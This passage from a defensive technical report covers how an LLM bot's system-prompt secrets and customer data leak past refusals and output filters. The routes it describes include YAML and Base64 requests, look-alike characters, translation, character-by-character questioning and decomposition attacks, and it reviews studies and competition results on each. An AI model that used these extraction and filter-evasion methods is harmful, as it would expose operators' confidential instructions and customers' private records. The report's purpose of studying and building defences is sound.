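The requested format also affects whether a model discloses anything for a detector to catch. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) found this in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, which tested seven mostly small or older models. They wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that the models never disclosed when asked directly. After checking that a model could produce another format, they asked it for the same text in that format. A separate language model judged each reply and counted even a fragment or a paraphrase as a leak.

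Requests for YAML obtained protected text from 50 to 96 percent of the system prompts, depending on the model. Requests for Base64 succeeded 4 to 26 percent of the time. Sahu and colleagues think the models treated a request for a configuration file as a formatting job rather than a request for a secret. That seems plausible, since the same models had refused plain requests for the same information. The Base64 rates may also be low because small models often garble long encoded strings and because the judge would have to decode a reply to detect the leak.

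The exact rates may be unreliable, because the fractions for three of the models imply sets of 29, 30 and 34 system prompts instead of 46. The strongest current models might refuse more of these requests, but when they do comply, they can probably encode the secret more accurately.

The requests that most often got past a refusal produced text that a filter can scan fairly easily. Suppose a request for YAML obtains Norvane's key 75 percent of the time and the filter catches 95 percent of unencoded keys. The key then reaches the visitor in about 4 percent of attempts. If a request for Base64 works only 15 percent of the time but the filter catches only 4 percent of encoded keys, the key reaches the visitor in about 14 percent of attempts. Norvane would therefore be wrong to neglect Base64 just because models usually refuse to produce it.

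Sahu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the refusals by having a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt. The new prompts had explicit rules against revealing any part of the secret, including through a change of format, and gave those rules priority over other requests. The attacks' success rate fell to between 4 and 63 percent with YAML and between 0 and 4 percent with Base64. The rewriting takes little effort and no retraining, so it seems worth doing. But a worst case of 63 percent is still poor, and for a few combinations of model and format the rewritten prompts leaked slightly more than the originals. Norvane would do better to keep the key out of the system prompt and let ordinary software use it on the model's behalf.

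### Normalising the text

An output filter can undo much of this rewriting by normalising the reply and decoding anything that looks encoded. It then scans every resulting version for secrets and flags any text it still cannot decode.

Unicode defines several standard forms for normalising text. The letter Å, for example, can be a single character or an A followed by a combining ring, and the NFC form turns both into the single character. A stronger form, NFKC, also turns ornamental letters into plain ones. Neither merges the Cyrillic K with the Latin K, because Unicode treats look-alikes as different characters. A filter needs a separate list of look-alikes, as *Stringalign* (2026) explains.

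*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, describes a full sequence of steps for normalizing text: replacing look-alike characters, simplifying quotation marks and dashes, stripping accents, deleting invisible formatting characters and collapsing repeated spaces. The study found that these steps helped when applied to the text being checked, but did harm when also applied to the training data, because they erased altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

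A longer list of look-alike characters can work worse than a short one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), also about AI-text detectors, compared a hand-picked list of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list. The full list removed 98 percent of the substituted characters and the short one only 62 percent, yet only the short list restored detection. The full list also raised false alarms on ordinary human writing for four of nine detectors. Invisible characters were much easier to handle, and removing them restored 97 percent of the altered documents exactly.

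The full list causes a problem for account numbers because it treats the digit 0 and the capital letter O as look-alikes. If the filter turns every 0 into an O, Ilse's number becomes KV-4471-9O26 and no longer matches the pattern. Norvane could apply the same change to its stored numbers before comparing them, but it would have to rewrite the pattern. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish whose normalisation avoids a similar problem by restoring letters that were replaced with digits but leaving numbers alone. Six kinds of disguise had lowered the classifier's average score by about 9 points, and normalisation recovered 6.9 of them. The researchers note that they tested it only on disguises they could generate themselves, not against an adaptive attacker.

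To find sensitive data broken up by separators, the filter can search a copy of the reply with spaces and punctuation removed. *PerceptFence* (2026), which protects data on screens that an AI assistant can see, has perhaps the most relevant measurement. On disguised numeric personal data, matching that ignored spacing scored 0.828, while a standard scanner scored 0.183. The study attributes the gap to normalisation, since both tools were built to find that kind of data. It does not report precision, which removing separators is likely to reduce.

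Suppose Norvane's bot writes, "Please pay by 14/03/2026." Without spaces and punctuation, that sentence ends in "by14032026". If the filter also ignores capitals, this matches the format of an account number, which is two letters followed by eight digits, and Norvane would block a large share of its payment reminders. Comparing the stripped text with a stored list of real account numbers, instead of a pattern, avoids nearly all of these false matches.

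Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. The stronger Unicode normalisation forms turn a subscript 5 into an ordinary 5, which changes the meaning of a formula, and *Data interference* (2025) notes that some writers call these forms "destructive" for that reason. Zero-width spaces legitimately mark where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other languages written without spaces between words. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned books, applies its harsher normalisation only to a temporary copy, not the text it stores. An output filter can likewise check a normalised copy and send the original reply if the copy contains nothing sensitive.

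Some systems change the outgoing message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) uses this as a defence against agents that hide data in harmless-looking messages, for instance by using a Cyrillic letter for 1 and its Latin look-alike for 0. Metere tested the company's own tool with 20 trials per technique. By default, the tool destroyed all the data hidden in invisible characters and look-alikes, but only flagged data hidden in Base64 or in the number of spaces. It removed that data too once the operator switched on full enforcement. Metere leaves those stricter steps off by default so that the tool does not mangle legitimate messages.

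The filter has to scan the outgoing text after cleaning it to catch a key that the bot has written with look-alike characters. Cleaning alone would turn the disguised key back into a working one, which the visitor would then receive.

### Decoding

Normalisation leaves most encodings unchanged. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), an injection detector for agents that make payments caught instructions disguised with look-alike characters, zero-width characters and HTML codes (the numeric codes that web pages use for special characters). It missed instructions in Base64 and in URL encoding (the percent signs and digits common in web addresses). The study recommends a decoding step for both.

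Deciding what to decode is difficult because an ordinary eight-letter word such as "password" is also valid Base64. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which looks for personal data in web traffic, always undoes URL and HTML encoding. It decodes Base64 only when a string fits a strict pattern and the result is mostly readable text, and it keeps both the encoded and decoded versions for the scan.

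A rule like this rarely flags long strings by mistake. Norvane's 20-character key takes up 40 symbols in hexadecimal, the same length as the identifiers that version-control software commonly gives to each saved change. A filter that blocked every hexadecimal string of that length would block both. If the filter decodes them first, the key becomes readable text, but a random identifier does so only if all 20 of its bytes happen to be printable characters. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable in plain English text, so the odds are (95/256)²⁰, or about 1 in 400 million. Mistakes are more likely with short strings. Eight random Base64 symbols decode to six bytes, and about one such string in 380 is readable. Even then, the filter raises an alarm only if the decoded text also looks like a secret.

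Text can be encoded more than once, so the filter should decode its own results and scan again. It needs a limit on the number of layers it decodes, because the number of versions to scan can grow quickly. With five decoders and three layers, a single reply could have 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 versions. Most decoding attempts would fail immediately, since most text is not valid in most encodings, but an attacker could design a reply to create as much work for the filter as possible. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) limits a pattern scanner's input to one mebibyte, roughly a million characters of English, for a similar reason. Software that uses the scanner can choose to scan only the beginning of longer input. An output filter should instead hold back the whole reply, since a secret could follow a million characters of padding.

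There is little evidence for the whole procedure. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* did not test compound encodings, and the measurements of normalisation come mostly from related problems such as detecting AI-written text. None of these studies reports both recall and false alarms for sensitive data after normalising, decoding and rescanning. The steps are sound in principle, but Norvane would have to measure their drawbacks on real traffic itself.

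### Text the filter cannot read

The filter will be unable to decode some strings. They may be encrypted, compressed or written in a scheme that the filter does not support, and an attacker can always invent another scheme. The filter can still treat unreadable text as a warning. *ClawGuard* (2026) does this for commands that an agent tries to run. It scores each command for signs of disguise, and the user must approve any command with a medium or high score before it runs.

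Signs of disguise can be useful even when the filter can read the text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the raw and normalised versions together, raising an alert when they differ in suspicious ways, and logging the characters that normalisation removed. For example, customers and billing software have no reason to put zero-width spaces between the digits of an account number, so an alarm on such a number is much more likely to be real than an alarm on an ordinary one. If Norvane had recorded only the normalised version, its staff would not know that anyone had tried to hide the number.

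Blocking everything unreadable causes far fewer false alarms in some systems than in others. A programming assistant constantly produces hashes, file identifiers and sample keys, and de Bourcy and colleagues report that their recogniser wrongly redacts such harmless strings. Norvane's bot mostly writes about tariffs and meter readings, and payment links might be its only regular source of random-looking text. If 5,000 of its million replies contain one, a rule against unreadable strings would add 5,000 false alarms. But Norvane's software creates those links, so the filter can check each one against a list of issued links and block any other long string it cannot decode.

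## Translation and language switching

A Finnish reply contains no odd characters or unreadable strings, so a check for encoded text would not flag it. The filter also can't undo a translation the way it undoes Base64, because no fixed rule turns the Finnish back into the original English. This matters less for an account number, which usually comes through translation unchanged, than for a confidential paragraph, which keeps its meaning but loses its wording.

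### Requests, answers and mixed text

An attacker can write the request in another language, ask for the answer in another language, or mix languages within one text. If a visitor writes to Norvane's bot in Finnish, the injection detector and the model's refusal have to work in Finnish. The output filter works as usual if the bot answers in English.

A visitor who writes in English but asks for an answer in Finnish mainly tests the output filter, because the injection detector only has to process English. The attack still fails if the model refuses the request.

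Text that mixes languages can be difficult for any control that inspects it. Some software identifies a text's language and then chooses a matching recogniser, which may be the wrong one for half of a bilingual sentence. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, however, mixed-language text was only slightly harder for data detectors than other irregular text.

Attackers can combine these methods. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes attacks in which someone translates an English request into a low-resource language (one with little text available for training), then translates the answer back. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a safety filter for AI agents, lists four multilingual disguises: keywords in mixed languages, low-resource languages, chains of translation, and a different language for each part of the answer. If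 testers report only that a "multilingual attack" succeeded, readers cannot know which control failed.

### What translation changes

Suppose Norvane's bot gives a visitor the following details, with an email address and a test card number added to Ilse's record:

"Ilse Maren's account number is KV-4471-9026. Her card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111, her email address is ilse.maren@example.com, and her bill is two months overdue."

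In Finnish, the same reply would be:

"Ilse Marenin tilinumero on KV-4471-9026. Hänen korttinumeronsa on 4111 1111 1111 1111, hänen sähköpostiosoitteensa on ilse.maren@example.com, ja hänen laskunsa on kaksi kuukautta myöhässä."

| Detector | English reply | Finnish reply |
|---|---|---|
| Account number pattern | Match | Match |
| Stored list of account numbers | Match | Match |
| Email pattern | Match | Match |
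| Card pattern with Luhn check | Match, supported by "card number" | Match, but no English context words |
| Stored list of surnames, whole words only | Match on "Maren" | No match on "Marenin" |
| Word overlap with the note "bill is two months overdue" | Match | No match |
| Trained recogniser | Probably finds the name | Depends on its training |
| Language model as judge | Probably notices the overdue bill | Probably notices it, if the model knows Finnish well |

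The surname list fails because Finnish adds an ending to the name to show possession. A filter that matches partial words would still find "Maren", but not if the bot wrote the name in Japanese or Russian script. Arabic and Hindi also have their own digits, so a pattern that matches only 0 to 9 will miss account numbers written in those digits unless the filter converts them first.

The missing context words are a more common problem. *PII detection in different languages*, in the documentation for Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio, explains that patterns work in any language but the context words used to raise confidence do not. Presidio covers only English by default. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists a pattern and a checksum for card numbers, but a pattern and context for dates. Presidio should therefore be more likely to detect Ilse's card number after translation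 than her date of birth.

Trained recognisers can also miss context clues after translation. In the English tests by de Bourcy and colleagues, recall on private dates fell from 0.894 with a clue in front of the date to 0.220 without one. A recogniser that can't recognise the Finnish for "date of birth" may do little better than the lower figure.

### Extracting system prompts through translation

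System prompts are mostly prose, so translation should hide them better than it hides account numbers. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) studied this in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, using models that are now old. They first sent plain requests to 11 models whose system prompts they knew. An extraction counted as successful if their best guess contained at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens in the right order. On average, they extracted more than two-thirds of the prompts on every model.

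Zhang and colleagues then tried to extract the hidden prompts of four deployed assistants, which they expected to have output filters. They mostly had no way to check whether an extracted prompt was genuine, so they asked for it in several languages, including some that share few words with English, and translated the results back by machine. If the versions agreed, the prompt was probably genuine, because a model is unlikely to invent the same text several times. On one assistant, the same request failed in English but worked in Japanese. They thought the likely reason was a filter that blocked the prompt's exact wording, though they could not inspect the service.

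Agreement between languages does not prove that the extracted text is accurate. For one assistant, Zhang and colleagues could compare their result with a published version of the system prompt. The extracted text was close, but in every language it lacked three sentences and had an extra one. They suggest that the developer had updated the prompt, which is plausible, but a model could also leave out the same sentences each time.

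In a separate experiment, they built an output filter that returned an empty reply if the output shared any five-word sequence with the system prompt. The filter cut the success rate of plain extraction to 0 percent on three models. They then asked three other models to alter their output by putting a symbol between words or using a letter-shift cipher. With the filter on, these attacks succeeded on about 0 percent of prompts for a small model, 35 percent for a medium one and 72 percent for a large one.

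Zhang and colleagues did not test translation against this filter, so those figures are not evidence about it. Most of the successes came from the inserted symbols, since none of the three models could use the cipher effectively. A filter could undo this by removing the symbols before it compares the texts. Translation would still defeat the comparison, because a Finnish version of an English prompt shares almost no five-word sequences with the original.

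A much larger study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), has since tested newer models. Each of 363 models had a random 16-character code in its system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it, even through translation. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to obtain the code, and succeeded with 296 of the models and with four others released later. In 170 of these 300 cases, the first successful request involved a language other than English, French in 119 of them.

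The agent started with requests for a French translation and set aside each model that disclosed the code, so it tried later methods only on models that hadn't disclosed it. The results therefore don't show that translation works better than other methods, or French better than other languages.

The study also tested refusal rather than filtering. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted a success only if the reply contained the exact code, unchanged by translation. An output filter with a stored copy of the code would have blocked all 300 replies, whatever language the rest of the reply was in.

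Late in the study, the agent held 544 conversations with 52 models, using translation, localisation and similar tasks in many languages, and obtained no codes. The models that never disclosed the code include many of the newest from leading developers. This suggests that switching languages is becoming a less reliable way to get past a refusal, although Zoppi Serpa and colleagues warn that other attacks might still work. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues measured how often an output filter recognises translated prose.

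### Languages that detectors cover

Makers of detectors often publish lists of supported languages. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers a set of filters that Amazon's cloud division offers for language models. The sensitive-information filter supports 17 languages, and the word filter supports three. Prompt-attack detection has two tiers. The more capable tier supports about 80 languages, but AWS has tuned it for only 17 of them and tested it on the rest. The other tier supports three. AWS warns that the filters are "ineffective" in unsupported languages.

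An operator could easily misread such a list. In about 60 languages, AWS has tested the injection detector that screens requests but does not support the data filter that screens answers. Patterns for rigid formats might still work in those languages, but Norvane would have to check.

This coverage is recent. AWS announced support for Spanish and French in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024) and for up to 60 languages six months later (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). It then added a check for leaked system prompts in model responses (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025).

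Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists eight languages on which the company trained and tested its injection detector. The detector can work in many others, but Microsoft says the quality may vary and tells customers to run their own tests. Limina, which makes software that removes personal data from text, lists more than 50 languages and also supports sentences that mix them. These lists don't measure recall, and a detector may miss far more in a supported language than in English.

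### Measured performance across languages

De Bourcy and colleagues published some of the most detailed figures for a single data detector. They tested their detector on a public benchmark, on synthetic text in a similar format, and on short texts with a clue before each personal detail.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, English and five other European languages | 0.937–0.969 | 0.886–0.905 |
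| Similar synthetic text, 13 other languages | 0.801–0.931 | 0.720–0.935 |
| Clue before the detail, English | 0.956 | 0.962 |
| Clue before the detail, 11 other languages | 0.715–0.821 | 0.651–0.926 |

Recall in the synthetic text was lowest for Hausa and highest for Portuguese. In the last test, every other language had lower recall than English, even though each text contained a clue. The size of that gap is uncertain because De Bourcy and colleagues elsewhere report recall of 0.863, not 0.956, for an English test with the same design and number of examples. Using the lower figure reduces the gap from 14–24 percentage points to 4–15.

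*REDACT* compares five detectors across 25 languages. Two large language models had the highest F1 scores in every language, and a rule-based detector had the lowest. Two trained recognisers ranked between them, and their order changed in a few languages. With only 40 test records per language, small differences are weak evidence. The benchmark includes mixed-language text, but the study does not report how mixing affected detection.

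The rule-based detector scored low on *REDACT*, but it might still catch a translated copy of Ilse's record. *REDACT* uses identity numbers, calendars and names from many countries, so a detector has to recognize each country's formats. Ilse's account number keeps Norvane's format when her record is translated into Finnish. An operator should test both translated records and records from other countries, because a filter could catch an English customer's data in Finnish but miss a Finnish customer's data.

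### Results on harmful requests

More studies have tested whether filters recognise harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several filters by F1 score. One older model scored 95 in English and 21 in Arabic, while a newer one scored 92 and 88. *SEALGuard* (2025), which used about 80,000 harmful requests in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, also found that existing filters did worse outside English.

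However, four of five filters recognised a larger share of harmful requests in Russian than in English on one pair of test sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), although one set may have been easier. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested models' own safeguards and found that they tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. Protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules, was the weakest.

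These results are somewhat relevant to injection detectors, which also have to classify requests by meaning, but they are poor evidence about output filters. A filter that cannot interpret an Arabic request may still find an account number in an Arabic reply if the digits match its pattern.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to translate each reply into English before scanning it. Existing English detectors can then use context words such as "card number". The filter should also scan the original, because translation might change a name or reformat a number.

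However, translation doesn't restore the original wording. Suppose the rule "The bot may discuss an account only with its holder" comes back from Finnish as "The bot may only discuss an account with its owner." Only two of the new sentence's eight three-word sequences appear in the original, and none of its five-word sequences do, so the filter that Zhang and colleagues tested would let it through.

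*Sentra-Guard* (2025) puts a translation step before a filter for harmful requests. It reports detection rates above 94 percent in Arabic and Hindi, false-alarm rates below 2.1 percent and a delay of at most 56 milliseconds, which seems acceptable for a chatbot. The detection rates should be treated with more caution because the study also shows a perfect precision-recall curve, which is hard to reconcile with missed attacks. If 50,000 of Norvane's million replies were not in English, a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent would add 1,050 false alarms.

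*MIPIAD* (2026) uses translation in a detector for indirect injection. Its dataset has over 1.43 million templates, but its tests cover only English and Bangla. The underlying models can handle more languages, but that doesn't show how well the detector would work in them.

Multilingual recognisers avoid the translation step. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines patterns with language models to find personal data in 13 low-resource settings. The system's F1 score was 82 percent higher than that of trained recognisers and 17 percent higher than that of language models used without examples. This approach suits an output filter because patterns can handle rigid formats while the language model interprets the surrounding text. But Norvane would need test data in every language it serves,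 including local names and identity numbers.

For confidential prose, a filter can compare meanings instead of words. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) applies this idea to harmful requests. A multilingual model turns each text into an embedding (here, one list of numbers for the whole text), and texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings in any language. The detector compares a new request with stored examples of known attacks using cosine similarity:

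similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Norvane could store an embedding for each sentence of its system prompt and compare every sentence of a reply with them. A Finnish translation of a rule should then score high against the original, even though they share no words.

This would not work well for account numbers. Two sentences that differ only in the number have nearly the same meaning, so the filter could confuse Ilse's account with someone else's. It might also block the bot's own refusals, because a sensible reply such as "I can only discuss an account with its holder" means almost the same as the rule in the system prompt. Norvane would have to leave such public rules out of the comparison and protect only the confidential sentences.

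Norvane could also limit replies to the languages its filter covers. This does not require understanding the data, but it does require software that identifies languages, which can be unreliable on short or mixed-language replies. The software should check each sentence separately, because one Finnish sentence in a long English reply might not change the overall result. The limit also would not stop a translated disclosure in a language Norvane allows.

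### The cost to multilingual users

Recognisers may protect people who don't write in English less well, because they miss more of their personal data, and may also block more of their harmless text. In the test by de Bourcy and colleagues that put a clue before each detail, about 4% of the items flagged in English were wrong, compared with 35% in Korean.

A rule against unexpected languages would be even harsher, since it could stop a Finnish speaker from getting help with a bill. A rule against mixed languages would affect people who switch languages in everyday conversation. Requests for translation are also usually innocent, so *SingGuard-NSFA* pairs each of its multilingual disguises with a harmless example.

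Norvane can avoid much of this drawback by basing the language limit on what each user is allowed to see. Once Ilse has logged in, she may see her own record in any language, so the filter only needs to check that the account number in the reply is hers. For visitors who have not logged in, the bot can answer in unsupported languages if the model's input contains only public information, with no customer records or confidential instructions.

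## Indirect extraction: fragments, hints and inference

Indirect extraction means learning protected data from fragments, hints or answers that never state it whole. A visitor can learn Ilse's account number this way even if no reply contains it in any language or encoding. The table shows four forms of indirect extraction, with replies that Norvane's bot might give to someone who is not Ilse.

| Form | Reply | What the visitor learns |
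|---|---|---|
| Fragment | "The last two digits are 26." | Part of the account number |
| Description or hint | "She lives on a lane named after the place where ships unload." | Probably Quay Lane |
| Yes-or-no answer | "Yes", when asked if the first digit is below 5 | Five of the ten possible digits are ruled out |
| By-product of another task | A letter to the customer, drafted on request, that offers a payment plan | Ilse is probably behind on her bills |

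A detector that judges one message at a time has little evidence of a leak. Norvane's pattern needs two letters and eight digits, so a fragment doesn't match, and a filter that blocked every two-digit number would block most replies about prices. The reply "Yes" is identical to thousands of harmless ones. Showing the detector the question as well would help with the yes-or-no answer, but a request for a single letter looks ordinary. The visitor can record the replies and combine them where Norvane can't see.

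### What counts as a leak

Studies define a leak differently. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of AI agents that work together, counts a leak only when the exact private value appears in the conversation, so it describes its results as a lower bound. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a full reveal, which states every component of a private fact, from a partial one, which states some but not all. *PrivDrift* (2026), which tests whether a model repeats a user's secret after the topic has changed, also counts reformatted and paraphrased versions of the secret. Leak rates from these studies are therefore not comparable.

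A more general approach is to ask how much the attacker's beliefs have changed. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "security adversary", who tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who tries to infer forbidden information from outputs that may all be permitted. Under this approach, a paraphrase of a confidential rule is clearly a leak, because the attacker now knows the rule. Revealing a password's length is a small leak if the attacker did not already know the length.

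A confirmed guess is also a leak, even though the visitor typed every character of the secret. If someone asks whether the account at 14 Quay Lane is KV-4471-9026 and the bot says yes, that person now knows whose number it is. A test that ignores any secret already in the model's input would miss this leak. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) applies such a rule to contact details, which removed 29 to 53 percent of the raw matches in its main experiment. The rule makes sense for measuring what a model memorised in training, since the model might be copying its input.

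*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) points out that the wording of a refusal, such as "I cannot provide that information" or "I'm sorry, I don't know", may reveal to an attacker whether the model has the data. Norvane's bot should give the same refusal whether or not an address has an account.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures these partial leaks in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely, so each such answer halves the number of candidates.

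Suppose a secret has six random characters, each drawn from 62 symbols (26 lower-case letters, 26 capitals and 10 digits). There are 62⁶, or about 56.8 billion, possible secrets (about 35.7 bits). Thirty-five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2³⁵, or about 34.4 billion, candidates, so an attacker needs at least 36 to be certain of finding the secret. Ten answers that each halve the candidates still leave about 55 million.

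An answer can reveal more or less than one bit. If an attacker guesses a whole secret and the bot says no, that rules out just one candidate in 56.8 billion. If the bot instead names one character, it reveals log₂ 62, or almost 6 bits, and six such replies disclose the whole secret. An attacker who already knows something about the secret needs fewer bits. Someone with an old letter that shows all but the last four digits of Ilse's account number needs only 13.3 more bits, or 14 yes-or-no answers. A password picked from a list of 1,000 common words has only about 10 bits in total.

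Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum number of queries for an attacker who accepts some chance of failure:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Here K is the number of equally likely secrets, ε is the acceptable chance of failure, and I is the average number of bits each answer reveals. For the six-character secret, with one bit per answer and a 10 percent chance of failure, N is at least 32. If each answer reveals twice as much, the minimum halves.

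They also ran attacks on seven models and found the same inverse relationship when attackers adjusted each query based on earlier answers. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the model's token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw its reasoning. The experiments measured information about whether an attack had succeeded, not about the secret itself, so they are weaker evidence about partial leaks than the formula might suggest. They are still a good reason for Norvane to hide the bot's reasoning and probabilities from visitors.

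Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage differently. If p is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer, their measure is

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Using base-2 logarithms, an attacker who goes from 10 to 90 percent confidence scores about 2.9. One who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 percent scores only about 0.03, although confidence rose ninefold in both cases. The researchers used this score to test an attack in which one model split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to a larger model behind input and output filters, and combined the answers. On biology questions, the better of two attacking models scored 0.95 with this method, against 0.43 with a standard jailbreak. The splitting method also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack instead of 1.15. The questions were about hazardous knowledge, not private records, but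 a visitor could combine account details in the same way.

The two measures give very different results for the six-character secret. After ten yes-or-no answers, the attacker has 10 of the 35.7 bits, but the chance of guessing the secret is still only 1 in 55 million, so Glukhov and colleagues' measure is practically zero. Their measure is better for judging the harm done so far, but bits are better for setting limits, because the attacker keeps those ten bits and can add to them in later sessions.

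### Query limits, budgets and rotation

A query limit might allow each visitor ten messages. This works if each answer reveals at most one bit, but a visitor could put several questions into one message or ask for whole characters. A leakage budget limits the estimated number of bits revealed instead of the number of messages. Norvane might decide that its bot can reveal at most 10 bits about any one secret, and block replies that would exceed that total.

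Each secret should have a single budget shared by all visitors. Otherwise four visitors with 10 bits each could together recover all 35.7 bits, as could one visitor who starts four conversations. However, a stranger could use up the shared budget and stop the bot from discussing Ilse's account with anyone. Norvane can avoid this by exempting Ilse once she has logged in.

Rotating a secret, or replacing it with a new random one, makes everything the attacker has learned about it useless. If no more than 10 bits about a six-character code can leak in a day and Norvane changes the code every night, the attacker always has at least about 55 million candidates left. Norvane can rotate an API key but not Ilse's address. Budgets also don't protect very small secrets. Whether Ilse is behind on her bills is at most one bit, so a single answer reveals it.

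Any such limit also affects honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that randomly withholds answers to keep the expected leakage below a chosen level. If an answer could leak up to one bit and the operator allows an average of 0.1, the defence returns only one answer in ten. Ten independent questions would then leak at most one bit in total on average, but a bot that answers so few questions is useless. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that limits leakage in this way must trade usefulness for safety.

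An operator can reduce the loss by limiting what the bot is for. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which draws on attacks from an online game where players try to extract a password, recommends restricting the application's domain, combining several defences and using adaptive ones. Norvane's bot does not need to write stories or programs, so refusing such requests would remove many opportunities for indirect extraction with little effect on customers.

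### The 2024 SaTML competition

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public contest that tested these ideas at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Teams first built defences for a chatbot whose system prompt contained a six-character secret like the one above, then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defences. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, which are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

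A defence could have three parts, each limited to 512 characters. The first was a set of instructions that followed the secret in the system prompt. The second was a short program that received the conversation, the model's output and the secret, and could change the output. The third was a filter that used another language model call. The organisers tested each defence on general knowledge and reasoning questions to exclude those that made the chatbot useless. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted by 39 teams.

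Attackers could practise without limit against copies of each defence that held random secrets. In the scored stage, the secret stayed fixed, each team had ten guesses per defence, and every extra chat lowered the team's score. Across both stages, 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4 percent) ended with a correct guess. Thirty-five of the 65 attacking teams extracted at least one secret, and every defence failed at least once.

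All three winning defences used decoys, false secrets placed near the real one. One team expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt, so it labelled a decoy as the first. Another listed five decoys and added text that described sharing the secret as harmful, hoping to trigger the model's safety training. The teams' programs also searched the output for altered forms of the secret. Between them, they checked for missing characters, letter-by-letter spelling, and Base64, Base32 and hexadecimal encoding.

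Two of the winning teams also removed information by changing the capitalisation of the output. A secret with five letters and one digit can be capitalised in 32 (2⁵) ways, so an attacker who knew every character in order but not the capitalisation had only a 31 percent chance of guessing the secret in ten tries. On GPT-3.5, a second model call could restore normal capitalisation in the rest of the text. This was unreliable on Llama-2, so one team left all of that model's replies in lower case.

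In the winning attacks, attackers avoided words that a filter might look for, asked for single characters or descriptions of characters, hid the request inside another task such as programming, or asked harmless questions first. They also identified the decoys and told the model to ignore them. The most successful attackers worked out how each defence operated and adapted to it.

Some defences let attackers check their results. When a defence responded differently to the real secret, a team could test a candidate by having the model output it, without using one of the team's ten guesses. Norvane's filter could have the same weakness if it compares replies with a stored list of account numbers. A visitor could ask the bot to repeat a number, and a block would confirm that the account exists. A filter that blocks every string in the account number format would not reveal this, but it would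 also block boiler part codes.

Longer chats succeeded more often. Roughly 10 percent of chats with four or more messages from the attacker succeeded, compared with 3 percent of chats with a single message. These longer chats made up about 15 percent of successful chats and about 6 percent of unsuccessful ones. The difference may be partly because attackers kept going when a chat looked promising and gave up early when it did not.

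The labels also hide some of the most indirect attacks. If a team extracted one character in each of six chats, the dataset labels the last chat a success and the other five failures. Debenedetti and colleagues checked a sample and found such cases rare. Still, a detector trained on these labels would learn to classify the first five chats as harmless.

### Decoys as an alarm

The competition's decoys were meant to mislead attackers. Security teams more often use them as alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a false secret. *Optional Traps* (2026), which tests decoys against AI agents that attack computer systems, describes "honeywords", false passwords stored so that any attempt to use one shows that someone has stolen the password file. Norvane could put a false API key in the bot's input and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries to use it. That alarm would work even if the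 key left the system in Finnish, in hexadecimal or one character at a time.

A decoy only helps if the attacker chooses it. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for this, where m is the number of real credentials, k the number of decoys and β the share of leaked decoys that the detector misses:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

If an attacker picks at random from one real key and four decoys, and the detector misses 1 percent of decoys, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.99, or 79 percent. If a label shows which key opens the billing database, the chance can fall to zero. Chauhan and Revankar avoid this by keeping real credentials in a separate store that the model's tools use and putting only unlabelled strings in the model's input.

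Scanning the model's output for decoys is faster than waiting for someone to use one, but much weaker against slow leaks. One detector of this kind caught only 3 of 50 synthetic conversations in which a secret leaked gradually.

### Secrets recovered from unrelated answers

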